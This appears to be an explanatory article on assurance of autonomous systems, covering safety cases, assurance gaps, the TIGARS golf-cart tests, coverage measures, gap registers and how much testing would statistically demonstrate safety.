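# Measuring how well autonomous systems are assured: metrics, benchmarks and the reporting of gaps

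## What is autonomy assurance, and what would count as progress in it?

Autonomy assurance is the part of engineering that deals with whether people have good grounds to rely on machines that act without a human at the controls. They include driverless cars, inspection drones, spacecraft, household robots and, more recently, AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Somebody has to decide that such a system is fit for the job before it goes into use, and assurance supplies the reasons for that decision. The practice is older than autonomy. Engineers in defence, nuclear power and medicine already write structured justifications for systems whose failure could kill.

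Regulators now want the same from the makers of driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers will have to show through a safety case that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) will treat the draft as adopted unless objections arrive within six months of its notice to governments, a period that runs into 2027. Officials who receive these safety cases will need a way to tell strong ones from weak ones and to judge how much the weak ones lack.

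### The basic terms, and a robot at the kerb

*Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) describes autonomy as a capability that lets a system act without direct control by a human operator. Assurance is confidence, justified by argument and evidence, that a system has the properties its users require in a stated setting. The international vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), emphasizes the grounds for that confidence and ties assurance to a claim. A claim is a true-or-false statement that names a property, sets limits on its value and on the uncertainty about it, and gives the conditions and period to which the statement applies. "The robot is safe" is not a claim in this sense because it gives no limits, conditions or period.

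In an invented example, a small delivery robot crosses a residential street 7 metres wide at 1.4 metres per second. The crossing takes 5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h covers just under 70 metres. A usable claim would be that, on at most one crossing in 100,000, the robot enters the roadway in front of a vehicle that is too close for it to get across in time. The claim would apply in daylight and dry weather, on streets with a 50 km/h limit, for as long as the present software version is in use.

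No single test supports a claim like that, so the developer breaks it into sub-claims: the sensors detect every approaching vehicle at 70 metres or more, the control software starts a crossing only when that stretch is clear, and the motors get the robot from kerb to kerb in 5 seconds. The developer can gather evidence for these from, respectively, detection trials on a test track, analysis of the code, and timed runs with a full load. The developer also has to show how the evidence supports the original claim because, as the defence analyst Tate puts it, "a pile of evidence is not an argument." The claims, reasoning and evidence together form an assurance case, which engineers call a safety case when its top claim is that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

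Some of the structure rests on assumptions, which *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) defines as claims asserted as true without justification. The robot's case makes at least two: that drivers keep to the speed limit, and that no parked van blocks the view. A car at 80 km/h covers 111 metres in 5 seconds, so a robot that looks only 70 metres down the road can pull out in front of it even when every component works as intended. Logicians would call the argument valid, because its conclusion follows from its premises, but unsound, because one premise is false. ISO/IEC/IEEE require an assurance case to be sound as well as convincing. The breakdown into sub-claims also needs justification, because three true sub-claims prove little if something they don't cover can go wrong.

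The delivery robot's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work, including daylight, dry weather and a 50 km/h limit. The term comes from driving automation, and the international specification *Road Vehicles* contains a taxonomy for describing such domains. Guidance from the University of York requires a developer to show that the vehicle operates safely inside the domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The delivery robot would therefore have to notice dusk or rain and stay on the pavement.

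If the developer cannot provide enough evidence, the York guidance allows for a narrower domain, which is a legitimate and common choice. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) observe in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that most systems in real use are reliable only within carefully set limits. Those limits are often what makes deployment feasible. A measure of assurance therefore makes sense only for a stated domain. For example, a robot may have an excellent assurance case for quiet streets at noon but none for the same streets at night.

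### Why older methods fall short

Autonomy weakens all five traditional sources of evidence listed in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019), a briefing on test and evaluation. They are exhaustive testing, formal verification (mathematical proof that a design meets its specification), design of experiments (choosing a limited set of test conditions from which to estimate behaviour in the rest), monitors that watch the system as it runs, and trained human operators.

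Exhaustive testing is infeasible because there are too many combinations of conditions. Suppose ten things matter to the robot at the kerb, such as the speed, distance and colour of the car, the angle of the sun and the state of the road surface. If each can take ten values, there are ten billion combinations, which would take more than 300 years to test at one per second. Even those tests would leave out everything that can change during the 5 seconds of the crossing.

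Design of experiments gets round this by sampling, but it relies on behaviour varying smoothly between the sampled points. If a braking system stops a vehicle properly at 40 and at 60 km/h, an engineer can reasonably expect it to do so at 50. Engineers cannot make the same inference about a learned vision system, which may detect a grey car at 60 metres and at 80 metres but lose it at 70, where low sun flattens the contrast. Tate pointed out that testers of autonomous systems cannot assume smoothness and often do not know all the relevant factors.

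One response is to find the regions where performance changes steeply and run extra tests there. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed a planning tool that does this by fitting a statistical model to simulated runs of the autonomy software. The tool helps less with unknown factors, since the simulation can vary only what somebody thought to include.

Formal verification faces a different obstacle, which is that a proof needs a specification. Engineers can write one for the robot's motor controller, but nobody can define in terms of pixels what counts as a vehicle. Bloomfield and colleagues call perception algorithms "notoriously difficult to specify", and they examined pointwise robustness, the substitute that verification researchers have favoured. A classifier is pointwise robust at an image *x* if it gives every image within a small neighbourhood of *x* the same label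 as *x*. This property is precise and sometimes provable, but the size of the neighbourhood is arbitrary, and no one can list in advance all the images around which the property ought to hold. Such a proof also gives no protection against someone covering up a stop sign.

Perception errors also differ in their consequences, but an accuracy figure counts them equally. Farrell and colleagues compare mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign, which causes a short delay, with mistaking it for a 30 mph limit. In another example, a system sees a picture of a person on the side of a moving bus and infers that a pedestrian is crossing the road.

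Systems can also change after release. If a developer updates the robot's software, or the robot itself goes on learning, the existing evidence describes an earlier version. Traditional operational testing concerns the system as it is today, but Tate wanted testers also to predict what a system that learns in service might become. Topcu and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about verification. They called for replacing the sequence of design, verify and deploy with provisional verification followed by continual re-checking of the assumptions. They also noticed a circularity that no test method removes: systems need proper assurance before they can go into service at scale, but that assurance cannot be complete until they do.

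These difficulties arise from a shift in what testers have to establish. According to Tate, military testers have mostly asked what a system can do, but for safety-critical systems the harder question is what it will not do. Success in a finite number of trials is weak evidence about this unless there is reason to think the system would also succeed in conditions that weren't tested. Tate therefore cared about how a system produces its results as well as the results themselves. He cited an analysis of PilotNet, an Nvidia neural network that steers a car from camera images. The network all but ignores the road surface and responds to features that mark where the road is not. An engineer who knows this can better guess how the car would behave in an unmarked car park than one who knows only that it stayed in its lane.

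The old tools still have some value. Tate kept design of experiments, observational studies, surveys and simulation in his toolkit. Bloomfield and colleagues ran conventional static analysis, which looks for errors in code without executing it, on the widely used vision software YOLO. They found ordinary programming faults: memory leaks, and unchecked operations that could load wrong but plausible-looking weights into the network.

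### What the field asked for in 2020

The Computing Community Consortium, a US body that helps computing researchers set long-range agendas, held workshops on assured autonomy in October 2019 and February 2020, and a third event to discuss the draft findings. The resulting report, by Topcu and colleagues, contains thirteen major findings, one of which is headed "Measuring the progress and characterizing the gaps". The participants judged that the problems of assurance are so broad and entangled that progress is hard to measure, and that the field therefore needs new benchmarks and testbeds. They thought a catalogue of existing capabilities and a set of acceptable reference systems might also help people set priorities and adjust their expectations.

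A benchmark would let two teams try their methods on the same street-crossing problem, and a testbed would give them a street to use. A catalogue could show a newcomer that, say, proofs are routine for motor controllers but not for pedestrian detection. A reference system would be a robot whose assurance people already accept, so that a new one could be compared with it. But the participants proposed no metric. They did not define a unit of progress or a scale for measuring gaps, and they did not return to the subject in their recommendations, which centre on a network of research institutes.

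In a 2026 write-up of a 2024 workshop, Farrell and colleagues still found that the lack of shared benchmarks made it difficult to compare approaches or measure progress, although competitions exist for some narrower tools such as neural-network verifiers. They listed curated benchmark cases and standard scoring rubrics among the deliverables for the next ten years.

### Tate's test of progress

David Tate, who worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that does research for the US government, had offered an answer in the month of the consortium's first workshop. He proposed to an audience of people who test military systems that progress is whatever improves the ability to make convincing assurance cases for systems with autonomous capabilities, and that everything else counts "not so much, at least not immediately."

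The proposal starts with the decision to authorise a system and works backwards. It identifies the case that would persuade the person deciding, then the arguments that case needs, the evidence those arguments need, the measurements that would yield the evidence, and the instruments that would take the measurements. For the delivery robot, a technique that records which parts of the image led the detector to report a clear road would count as progress, because it supports a sub-claim that track trials alone support only weakly. A technique that makes the detector 5 per cent faster would count only if some claim in the case depends on speed.

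This is a better criterion than a count of papers or test miles, because it ties research to a use. Its weakness is the word "convincing". Officials differ in what convinces them, and a polished case can persuade without being sound, as the speeding car shows. If officials became less demanding, approval would be easier to win and the field would seem to have progressed when nothing had improved. Tate's criterion can also separate useful work from useless work, but it can't measure how far a given system still has to go. Finding and describing what is missing from a particular case is a separate task with its own methods.

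Tate rejected the level of autonomy as a measure of how hard a system is to assure. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the standard behind the car industry's familiar levels, bases each level on the roles that designers expect the human and the machine to play, not necessarily on how well either plays them. Partial autonomy can be harder to assure than full autonomy. If the delivery robot has a remote operator who takes over whenever the detector is unsure, the developer must also support claims about video delay, the operator's attention, and how fast a person grasps an unfamiliar scene. An operator who needs 8 seconds to respond cannot help during a 5-second crossing. Tate asserted that real-time teamwork with humans demands more sophisticated assurance cases than full autonomy would. He presented no data for this, but the reasoning is easy to follow.

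A description of difficulty probably needs several dimensions. Some participants in the 2024 workshop scored case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, including the openness of the environment, the complexity of perception and how quickly a human would have to take over. Every case scored 4 or 5 on risk, while scores for take-over time ranged from 1 to 5. Farrell and colleagues call the scores subjective, and the exercise is best read as a sketch of what a proper scale might contain.

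### Three things a number might describe

People discussing progress in assurance often conflate how well a system performs, how strong the case for that system is, and how capable the field's methods are. Each can change without the others, so a measure of one may provide no information about the other two.

Performance is a fact about the robot. If the robot enters the road unsafely once in 1,000 crossings, and a better camera reduces that to once in 5,000, its performance has improved whether or not anyone has collected evidence of it.

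The strength of the case depends on what people are entitled to conclude from the evidence. One unsafe entry in 1,000 trial crossings and 100 in 100,000 give the same estimated rate, but the larger trial leaves much less uncertainty about the true rate. ISO/IEC/IEEE make the general point that reducing uncertainty improves the basis for a decision even when the estimate doesn't change. The case can even weaken when performance improves, because a software update that makes the robot safer also makes part of its test record obsolete.

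The capability of methods is what any competent team could establish with a given amount of work. Suppose a new search tool needs only 200 simulated runs to find the sun angle at which the detector fails, where older tools needed 20,000. The methods have improved, but no robot is safer yet, and the case for the existing robot is somewhat weaker because its developer now knows of a failure. A company that runs ten times as many trials with the old tools strengthens its own case but does not improve the methods. Tate's criterion is about methods. The benchmarks that Topcu and colleagues wanted could apply to any of the three, and the researchers did not specify which they meant.

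Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. Topcu and colleagues raised a related worry by asking whether liability waivers for manufacturers would encourage "gaming" of safety standards. Suppose the delivery company pays its engineers a bonus for reducing the number of emergency stops. The easiest way to earn the bonus is to make the robot slower to brake. The count would fall, but the missing stops may include ones that were preventing collisions.

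## Where does assurance fall short, and how can a gap be identified?

An assurance gap is the difference between the assurance a use requires and what the available argument and evidence demonstrate. A gap is different from a fault. A delivery robot may cross the road safely in rain and still have a gap because its developer has no evidence that it does. A robot with a known weakness may have no gap if the developer has measured the weakness and restricted the robot's use accordingly. Identifying gaps therefore requires examining what people know about a system as well as the system itself.

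In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) asked what is missing before AI-based autonomous systems, as a class, can reach an integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. They looked for the answer in the causes of uncertainty in assurance arguments. The missing parts are easier to locate with the "4+1" principles of software safety assurance, which summarise what the many software safety standards have in common.

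### The 4+1 principles

The principles begin with requirements, which must address every way the software could contribute to a hazard. Engineers can list these ways for a brake controller, which might brake too late, too weakly or not at all, but the list for a self-driving car in a city is open-ended. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, call the resulting doubt "specification uncertainty". Developers can't be sure that their acceptance criteria are complete, or that they have described the operational design domain well enough to judge whether the training and test data represent it.

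Requirements must also keep their intent as engineers break them down into detail. For example, engineers turn "Do not hit pedestrians" into a detection rate, and then turn the detection rate into a collection of labelled images. Those images are in effect the network's most detailed specification. If they contain no wheelchair users, the specification omits people the original requirement was meant to protect, even though no one wrote a wrong requirement.

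The finished software must then satisfy its requirements. This is hard to show for a learned system because its behaviour may change abruptly between tested inputs, and because there is no specification for perception that the software could be proved to meet.

Developers must also find and mitigate hazardous behaviour that the design itself introduces. The traditional method is to assume that each component fails in turn and trace the effects. This works poorly for a neural network, which can misread a scene even when every component is working.

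The "+1" principle is that confidence that the other principles are met should be proportional to the risk. Current practice tends to do the reverse, because perception is often both the function that safety depends on most and the one with the least evidence.

Knowing which principle a gap falls under helps a developer choose the remedy. Another 10,000 test runs will help if the requirement is good and there is too little evidence that the system meets it, but they won't fix a requirement that left somebody out.

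### Why the gaps arise

The underlying cause is complexity. Burton and McDermid define a complex system as one whose parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody could predict from knowledge of the parts and their interactions alone. Complexity creates what they call the semantic gap, the difference between the functions people intend a system to have and the functions they manage to specify. The gap widens when the environment or the system is unpredictable. It widens further when machines take over decisions from people, because a human driver brings an understanding of context that nobody wrote down.

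Suppose a driverless shuttle has to yield to people who are about to cross. A human driver can usually tell someone waiting to cross from someone chatting at the kerb, but the engineers need a rule, so they define these people as anyone who stands within a metre of the kerb and faces the road. The rule misses a woman who steps out while looking back at a friend. If the shuttle fails to yield to her for that reason, its specification was insufficient. If the rule did cover her but the camera failed to distinguish her dark coat from a dark hedge, the shuttle's performance was insufficient.

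Either insufficiency can make a system unsafe. Each also creates assurance uncertainty, because developers who can't be sure they have found every such case can't be sure the safety argument is complete. Burton and colleagues recommend causal models of the system and its environment as a partial remedy. Such a model might record that low sun causes glare, that glare and a wet road together reduce contrast, and that low contrast causes missed detections. Engineers can then check whether the requirements mention each cause and whether the tests vary sun and wet roads together. The model will still omit any cause its builders don't know about, and Burton and colleagues accept that some uncertainty will always remain. They therefore want assurance to be iterative and open about how strong each safety claim is.

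### Comparing a system with the standards

The most orderly way to find a gap is to check whether the system can comply with each clause of an existing standard, and then whether any clause covers each of the system's hazards. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for functional safety, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out that it omits hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies or limited performance when nothing has malfunctioned. The industry wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for those.

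Aviation has the clearest example of gap analysis applied to the standards themselves. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) examines how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used to certify AI in safety-critical aeronautical systems. EUROCAE, a European standards body, prepared it jointly with its American counterpart, SAE International, which published it as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). The journalist Warwick, in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, reported the conclusion that the existing standards are inadequate and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance. According to AIN (2021), the statement also contains proposed use cases and a staged plan for a future standard.

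SAE International and EUROCAE's committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), attribute the problem to three assumptions in existing standards that machine learning breaks. The standards assume that engineers build from knowledge, in the form of requirements and models, but machine learning builds from data. They also assume that humans design software for other humans to read and audit, but people cannot directly understand the design of a complex learned model. Finally, they assume that an auditor can trace source code back to functional requirements, which is impossible when a machine has produced the low-level design.

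The new standard will close only part of the gap. In the 2025 draft, the committee restricted the first issue to models that learn from labelled data and stop learning before deployment. It also excluded information security, human factors, and functions above level C on aviation's scale of development assurance, meaning those whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. It also lists a further gap analysis, for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), due in June 2027.

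Regulators are moving on a similar timetable. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the EU's aviation safety agency published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025 and, as of September 2026, had not yet responded to the public comments. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. More than five years after the statement of concerns, the industry has described the gap precisely but still has no finished standard to fill it.

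### Searching the argument for doubts

A system can comply with every relevant clause of a standard and still have a weak safety case, because standards cover only what their writers foresaw. Reviewers can also search the case itself for assurance deficits, which are specific gaps in knowledge that prevent full confidence in a claim. They find these by looking for defeaters, or reasons to doubt. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence, even if accurate, supports the claim.

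Suppose a safety case claims that a shuttle misses at most one pedestrian in a million because its two separately developed detectors each miss one in 1,000. A log showing that both detectors missed the same ten people in the last 100,000 encounters would rebut the claim. A reviewer without such a log can still undercut it by asking what justifies multiplying the two failure rates, since multiplying them is correct only if the detectors fail independently.

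Experiments support that doubt. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, reviewed studies of conventional software in which adding a second, different program cut failures by a factor of ten to a hundred on average. The gain was much smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently, and one explanation is that separate teams make similar mistakes on the same hard cases. With a gain of that size, the two detectors would together miss between one pedestrian in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

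To search for gaps systematically, a reviewer checks every part of the assurance case. For each claim, the reviewer asks what would make it false. For each piece of evidence, the reviewer asks where it came from and whether it bears on this claim or only on a similar one. Where a claim is broken into sub-claims, the reviewer looks for a stated reason why the sub-claims are enough. Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend counter-cases, in which someone deliberately argues that the system is unsafe, to guard against the bias of people who want it approved. Whether the remaining doubts can be quantified is a separate problem.

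### What TIGARS found with a golf cart

Bloomfield and colleagues drafted an outline assurance case for an autonomous vehicle and traced each claim to the evidence it would need. They identified a gap wherever no available technique could supply that evidence. The work was part of TIGARS, a project that ran from 2018 to 2020 and involved the British safety consultancy Adelard, City University in London, two Japanese universities and the Japanese company Witz.

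One such gap was in the tools for checking software. Much machine-learning software is written in Python, for which the project found almost no tools for static analysis or formal verification. Bloomfield and colleagues recommended that researchers create such tools and that, until they exist, organisations consider rewriting safety-critical Python code in a language that supports verification.

The project also had a modified Yamaha golf cart, intended as a taxi on private land. It used the vision network YOLO, a stereo camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The team tested the cart in a fully virtual environment called ViViD and in a small test room, where it drove on rollers towards printed panels.

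In the test room, YOLO often classified a panel showing the back of a car as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture, and it labelled some nearby equipment a fridge. The cart sometimes braked for an object at a fixed, safe distance. After a single brake command, it would not accelerate until it had stopped completely. The lidar, which was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, failed to detect an obstacle there or misjudged its distance. When the team moved the obstacle within the lidar's view, the cart braked, but the log showed that it should have braked much earlier.

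The poor detection, the forced stop and the blind-spot failure had not appeared in ViViD. The virtual tests had focused on the control algorithm and relied on assumptions about how the bought-in equipment would behave. ViViD also had timing faults. It processed only about 57 seconds of data per minute, so it fell steadily further behind, and the lag varied between runs. A team that changes the software and reruns a test in such a simulator can't tell whether a different result comes from the change or from the simulator.

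The team had to scale down speeds and distances to fit the test room, and the vision sensors became less reliable at short range. Some of the failures may therefore reflect the room more than how the cart would perform on a road. Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that many of the problems had nothing to do with machine learning but undermined confidence in the test equipment, which made even expected results hard to trust.

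A separate experiment showed that improving a system can open a gap in its assurance. The researchers retrained a classifier that sorts computer-network sessions into clean ones and attacks. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously got right. About 3,000 others must have changed from wrong to right. If a vehicle's vision network had been compensating for a weakness in the lidar, similar retraining could remove that protection even as the average score rose.

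The project's recommendations follow from these findings:

- Developers should plan the assurance strategy as part of the design, and the case should cover whether the system will stay trustworthy as well as whether it is trustworthy at release.
- They should state and justify the role of each kind of simulation and establish how far they can trust the simulator.
- They should use diverse components but look for evidence on shared failures, and check for new errors after retraining.
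- They should include deliberate attacks in the hazard analysis, since someone who tampers with a lens can stop a vehicle as surely as a broken camera can.
- Standards bodies should cut duplicated work and write an introductory guide for software companies new to safety engineering.

### Sorting scenarios and measuring coverage

The test room turned the cart's difficulty with the blind spot from something the team did not know into something it did. ISO 21448 makes that movement the basis of a method. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, which gives four areas:

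| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An adult crosses in daylight, and the shuttle stops | Low sun blinds the camera, and the developer knows it |
| **Unknown** | An untested scene that the shuttle would handle correctly | A man carrying a large mirror, whom the detector would miss and nobody has thought of |

Developers shrink the known hazardous area by changing the design or restricting where the system operates. They shrink the unknown hazardous area through road trials, varied simulations and analysis of what might trigger a failure. A software update can turn a safe scenario into a hazardous one without anybody noticing, as the 784 sessions show.

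Burton and McDermid point to a serious omission in the standard, which requires an argument that unknown hazardous scenarios are sufficiently unlikely but gives no guidance on setting a quantitative criterion for how many may remain. They add that the hardest scenarios to predict involve complex interactions between the states of the environment and the system.

Coverage measures are meant to show how much of the operational design domain the tests have explored. Total miles or hours do this badly because a vehicle can accumulate them on the same road in the same weather. Kuhn (2024), in *Challenges of Assured Autonomy*, includes combinatorial measures among the newer approaches. These give the fraction of possible combinations of conditions that appear in at least one test. For *k* factors with *v* values each, there are C(*k*, *t*) × *v*^*t* ways to combine *t* values from different factors,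 where C(*k*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* factors from *k*.

Ten factors with ten values each have far too many combinations to test exhaustively, but only 45 × 100 = 4,500 pairs of values. Each test run covers 45 pairs, and about 120 well-chosen runs can cover them all. There are 120,000 triples. The measure is useful because it shows which combinations are missing, so a team knows what to test next. A high score is weaker evidence, because it depends on somebody having listed the right factors, and a network that succeeds once at dusk in rain may still fail when the angle of the light changes slightly.

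### A worked entry in a gap register

A hypothetical shuttle service illustrates how these ideas work together. The shuttle travels at up to 30 km/h on a university campus, by day and at dusk, in dry weather and rain. It needs about 13 metres to stop, assuming a half-second reaction time and moderate braking. The developer claims that, throughout this domain, the detector fails to report at most one pedestrian in 1,000 by the time the shuttle is 20 metres from them.

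The evidence consists of 6,000 recorded encounters with three misses, a seemingly comfortable rate of one in 2,000. The developer then sorts the recordings by light (day or dusk), weather (dry or rain), clothing (pale or dark) and view (clear or partly blocked), and finds no encounters at dusk in rain. The size of this gap depends on how coverage is measured. The tests cover 23 of the 24 pairs of values (96 per cent), but only 12 of the 16 complete combinations (75 per cent). Weighted by expected exposure, coverage is 92 per cent, because timetables and weather records suggest that 8 per cent of real encounters will happen at dusk in rain.

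The gap could be large enough to invalidate the claim. If the detector missed one pedestrian in 20 at dusk in rain and one in 2,000 otherwise, the overall rate would be about 4.5 in 1,000, more than four times the limit. Closing the gap requires measuring the miss rate directly at dusk in rain. About 3,000 independent encounters in those conditions without a miss would support the limit there with 95 per cent confidence.

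The resulting entry might look like this. It is an illustration, and no standard prescribes this form.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim affected | The detector misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000 at 20 metres, throughout the domain |
| Kind of gap | Missing evidence: no encounters at dusk in rain |
| Severity | High: a miss could kill, and the condition accounts for about 8 per cent of expected encounters |
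| Owner | Head of perception testing |
| What would close it | About 3,000 independent encounters at dusk in rain without a miss; or a restriction that keeps the shuttle parked at such times, with evidence that the restriction works |

TIGARS provides a precedent in its tables, which list an area, the gap within it and the project's response. The tables were made for a research programme and had no columns for severity or owner. A company would need both to decide what to fix before release and to know whom to ask about it.

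If the developer also notices that nobody decided whether a child on a scooter counts as a pedestrian, that belongs in a separate entry, because it is a gap in the specification and more encounters at dusk will not close it. The number of open entries is a poor measure of progress. It rises when a diligent team looks harder, and a manager can lower it by merging entries or telling people to stop looking. The developer also needs to reopen entries when the software changes.

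### Gaps that nobody has thought of

A register can contain only gaps that someone has noticed, so it omits those that arise from what Burton and McDermid call ontological uncertainty, which is complete ignorance of something relevant. If the most dangerous gaps are of this kind, a register that looks complete could give false reassurance.

The objection is correct about individual gaps, but a team can learn something about the total from how often it discovers new ones. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953, crediting Alan Turing with the idea. Suppose the shuttle fleet drives 40,000 km and analysts trace the detector's misses to 23 distinct causes, eight of which occurred only once. Each of those eight misses would have surprised a team that had seen only the rest of the record, because its cause appears nowhere else. The estimated rate of misses from causes not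 yet seen is therefore 8 / 40,000, or one every 5,000 km. If only four causes had occurred just once after 80,000 km, the estimate would fall to one every 20,000 km, and the team would have some evidence that its exploration was working.

The estimate holds only while conditions stay the same, so the earlier count becomes less reliable after a move to a new campus, the first winter or a retraining of the network. The estimate also depends on how analysts divide the causes. If they record morning glare and evening glare as one cause, there are fewer singletons and the system looks better understood. Finally, somebody has to notice each miss, which may not happen when the pedestrian steps back in time.

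The worst limitation of discovery rates is that they give little information about the rare events that people fear. A cause that kills someone once in ten million kilometres will almost certainly be absent from a 40,000 km record and adds next to nothing to the estimate. Discovery rates therefore mostly reflect unknowns that a fleet would soon have met anyway.

Burton and McDermid argue that engineers must build systems that can handle events nobody foresaw. A simple version is a separate monitor that slows and stops the vehicle when its sensors disagree or fail. This fallback needs its own assurance claim and evidence. On the TIGARS cart, the safety monitor included the lidar, which missed an obstacle in a blind spot. Stopping is not always safe either. According to the project's hazard analysis, a vehicle may come to rest in the middle of a junction.

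## How much testing would show that a system is safe enough?

The campus shuttle's gap register required about 3,000 encounters at dusk in rain without a miss. The formula behind that number works for any measure of exposure (the amount of use in which a failure could occur), such as encounters, kilometres or flight hours. A company can afford the testing needed for a modest requirement like the shuttle's, but testing for the rates of fatal failure that people accept from cars and aircraft would take longer than the product stays in use.

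### The basic bound

Suppose a vehicle's collisions happen independently of one another at a constant average rate of λ per kilometre. The number of collisions then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of covering *T* kilometres without any is e^(−λ*T*). Let *r* be the highest rate that the acceptance criterion allows. A vehicle at exactly that rate has a probability of e^(−*rT*) of finishing the test with a clean record, and a worse vehicle has a smaller one. The developer chooses *T* so that this probability is 1 − *C*, where *C* is the desired confidence. Solving for *T* gives

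*T* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *r*

At 95 per cent confidence the numerator is almost exactly 3, so the vehicle has to drive without a collision for three times the average distance that a barely acceptable vehicle would drive between collisions.

In the University of York's post *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), the safety engineer Simon Burton gave a German example in which crash statistics suggested a target of one collision per 3.85 million km. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system meets this target would take about 11.5 million km of driving without a collision (3.85 million times 2.996; the post prints 11.6). The distance depends heavily on the confidence level. ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe one, and its own example uses 67 per cent, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). The German target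 would require 4.3 million km at 67 per cent confidence and 17.7 million at 99 per cent.

A developer can also plan a test that tolerates some collisions. If *m* = *rT* is the number of collisions that a barely acceptable vehicle would average during the test, the probability that it has at most *k* is

e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + … + *m*^*k*/*k*!)

Setting this to 5 per cent with *k* = 1 gives *m* = 4.74, which corresponds to about 18.3 million km. The required distance rises to 24.2 million km with two collisions and 29.9 million km with three.

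The developer has to choose among these tests before starting. Suppose a team plans for 11.5 million km, has one collision, and decides to carry on to 18.3 million. This gives a vehicle exactly at the limit a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5 to 7.6 per cent. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a fixed test after a failure.

Vehicles that are safer than required often fail the test too. One with half the permitted collision rate has only a 22 per cent chance of covering 11.5 million km without a collision, and even one with a tenth of the permitted rate fails about a quarter of the time. Sequential tests, which reassess the evidence as it arrives, let a developer continue testing after a collision without losing the statistical guarantee, but they rarely shorten the test for a vehicle that has had no collisions. Betschinske and colleagues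 calculate that, at 99 per cent confidence, a standard sequential test could do so only if the developer accepted a roughly 92 per cent or higher chance of rejecting a vehicle that is safer than the limit.

### Aircraft software and road deaths

Aviation researchers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software whose probability of failure has to lie between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, the formula requires 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers running in parallel would need 340 years. Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix faults, and found that these also require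 too much testing.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the requirements for critical software are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often near or beyond the limit of what they can demonstrate. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour had prompted the work. Running without failure is weak evidence that a system meets such a requirement. If all failure rates are considered equally plausible at the start, a system that has run for *T* hours without failing has a probability of *T*/(*T* + *t*) of surviving another *t* hours. After 10,000 hours without failure, the probability of surviving another 10,000 is therefore only 50%.

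Standards have not settled how much testing is enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) points out that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing most strongly at its highest integrity level but also acknowledges that very high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

The best-known figures for cars come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND. It estimated that demonstrating reliability in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions. American roads see about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing with 95 per cent confidence that autonomous cars match that rate would take 275 million miles without a death. Gardner Web's *Years of Testing Needed to Prove Safety of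 Autonomous Vehicles* reported that 100 cars running nonstop would need 12 years to cover that distance, while 10,000 cars would need about six weeks. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. Its successor, Waymo, has since passed 270 million driverless miles by its own count, but it drove them in public service and with many versions of its software.

Showing that a car is *better* than human drivers takes much longer. RAND estimates that demonstrating a 20 per cent improvement would take 5 billion miles of driving. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance, and a car that is 20 per cent safer would cause about 43. Chance alone moves a count of that size up or down by six or seven, so a shorter test could not reliably tell the two apart.

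*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all based such estimates on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The choice of distribution matters little with 43 observed deaths but a lot with two. In the second case, the normal approximation gives an upper limit of 4.3 expected deaths, while the Poisson formula gives 6.3.

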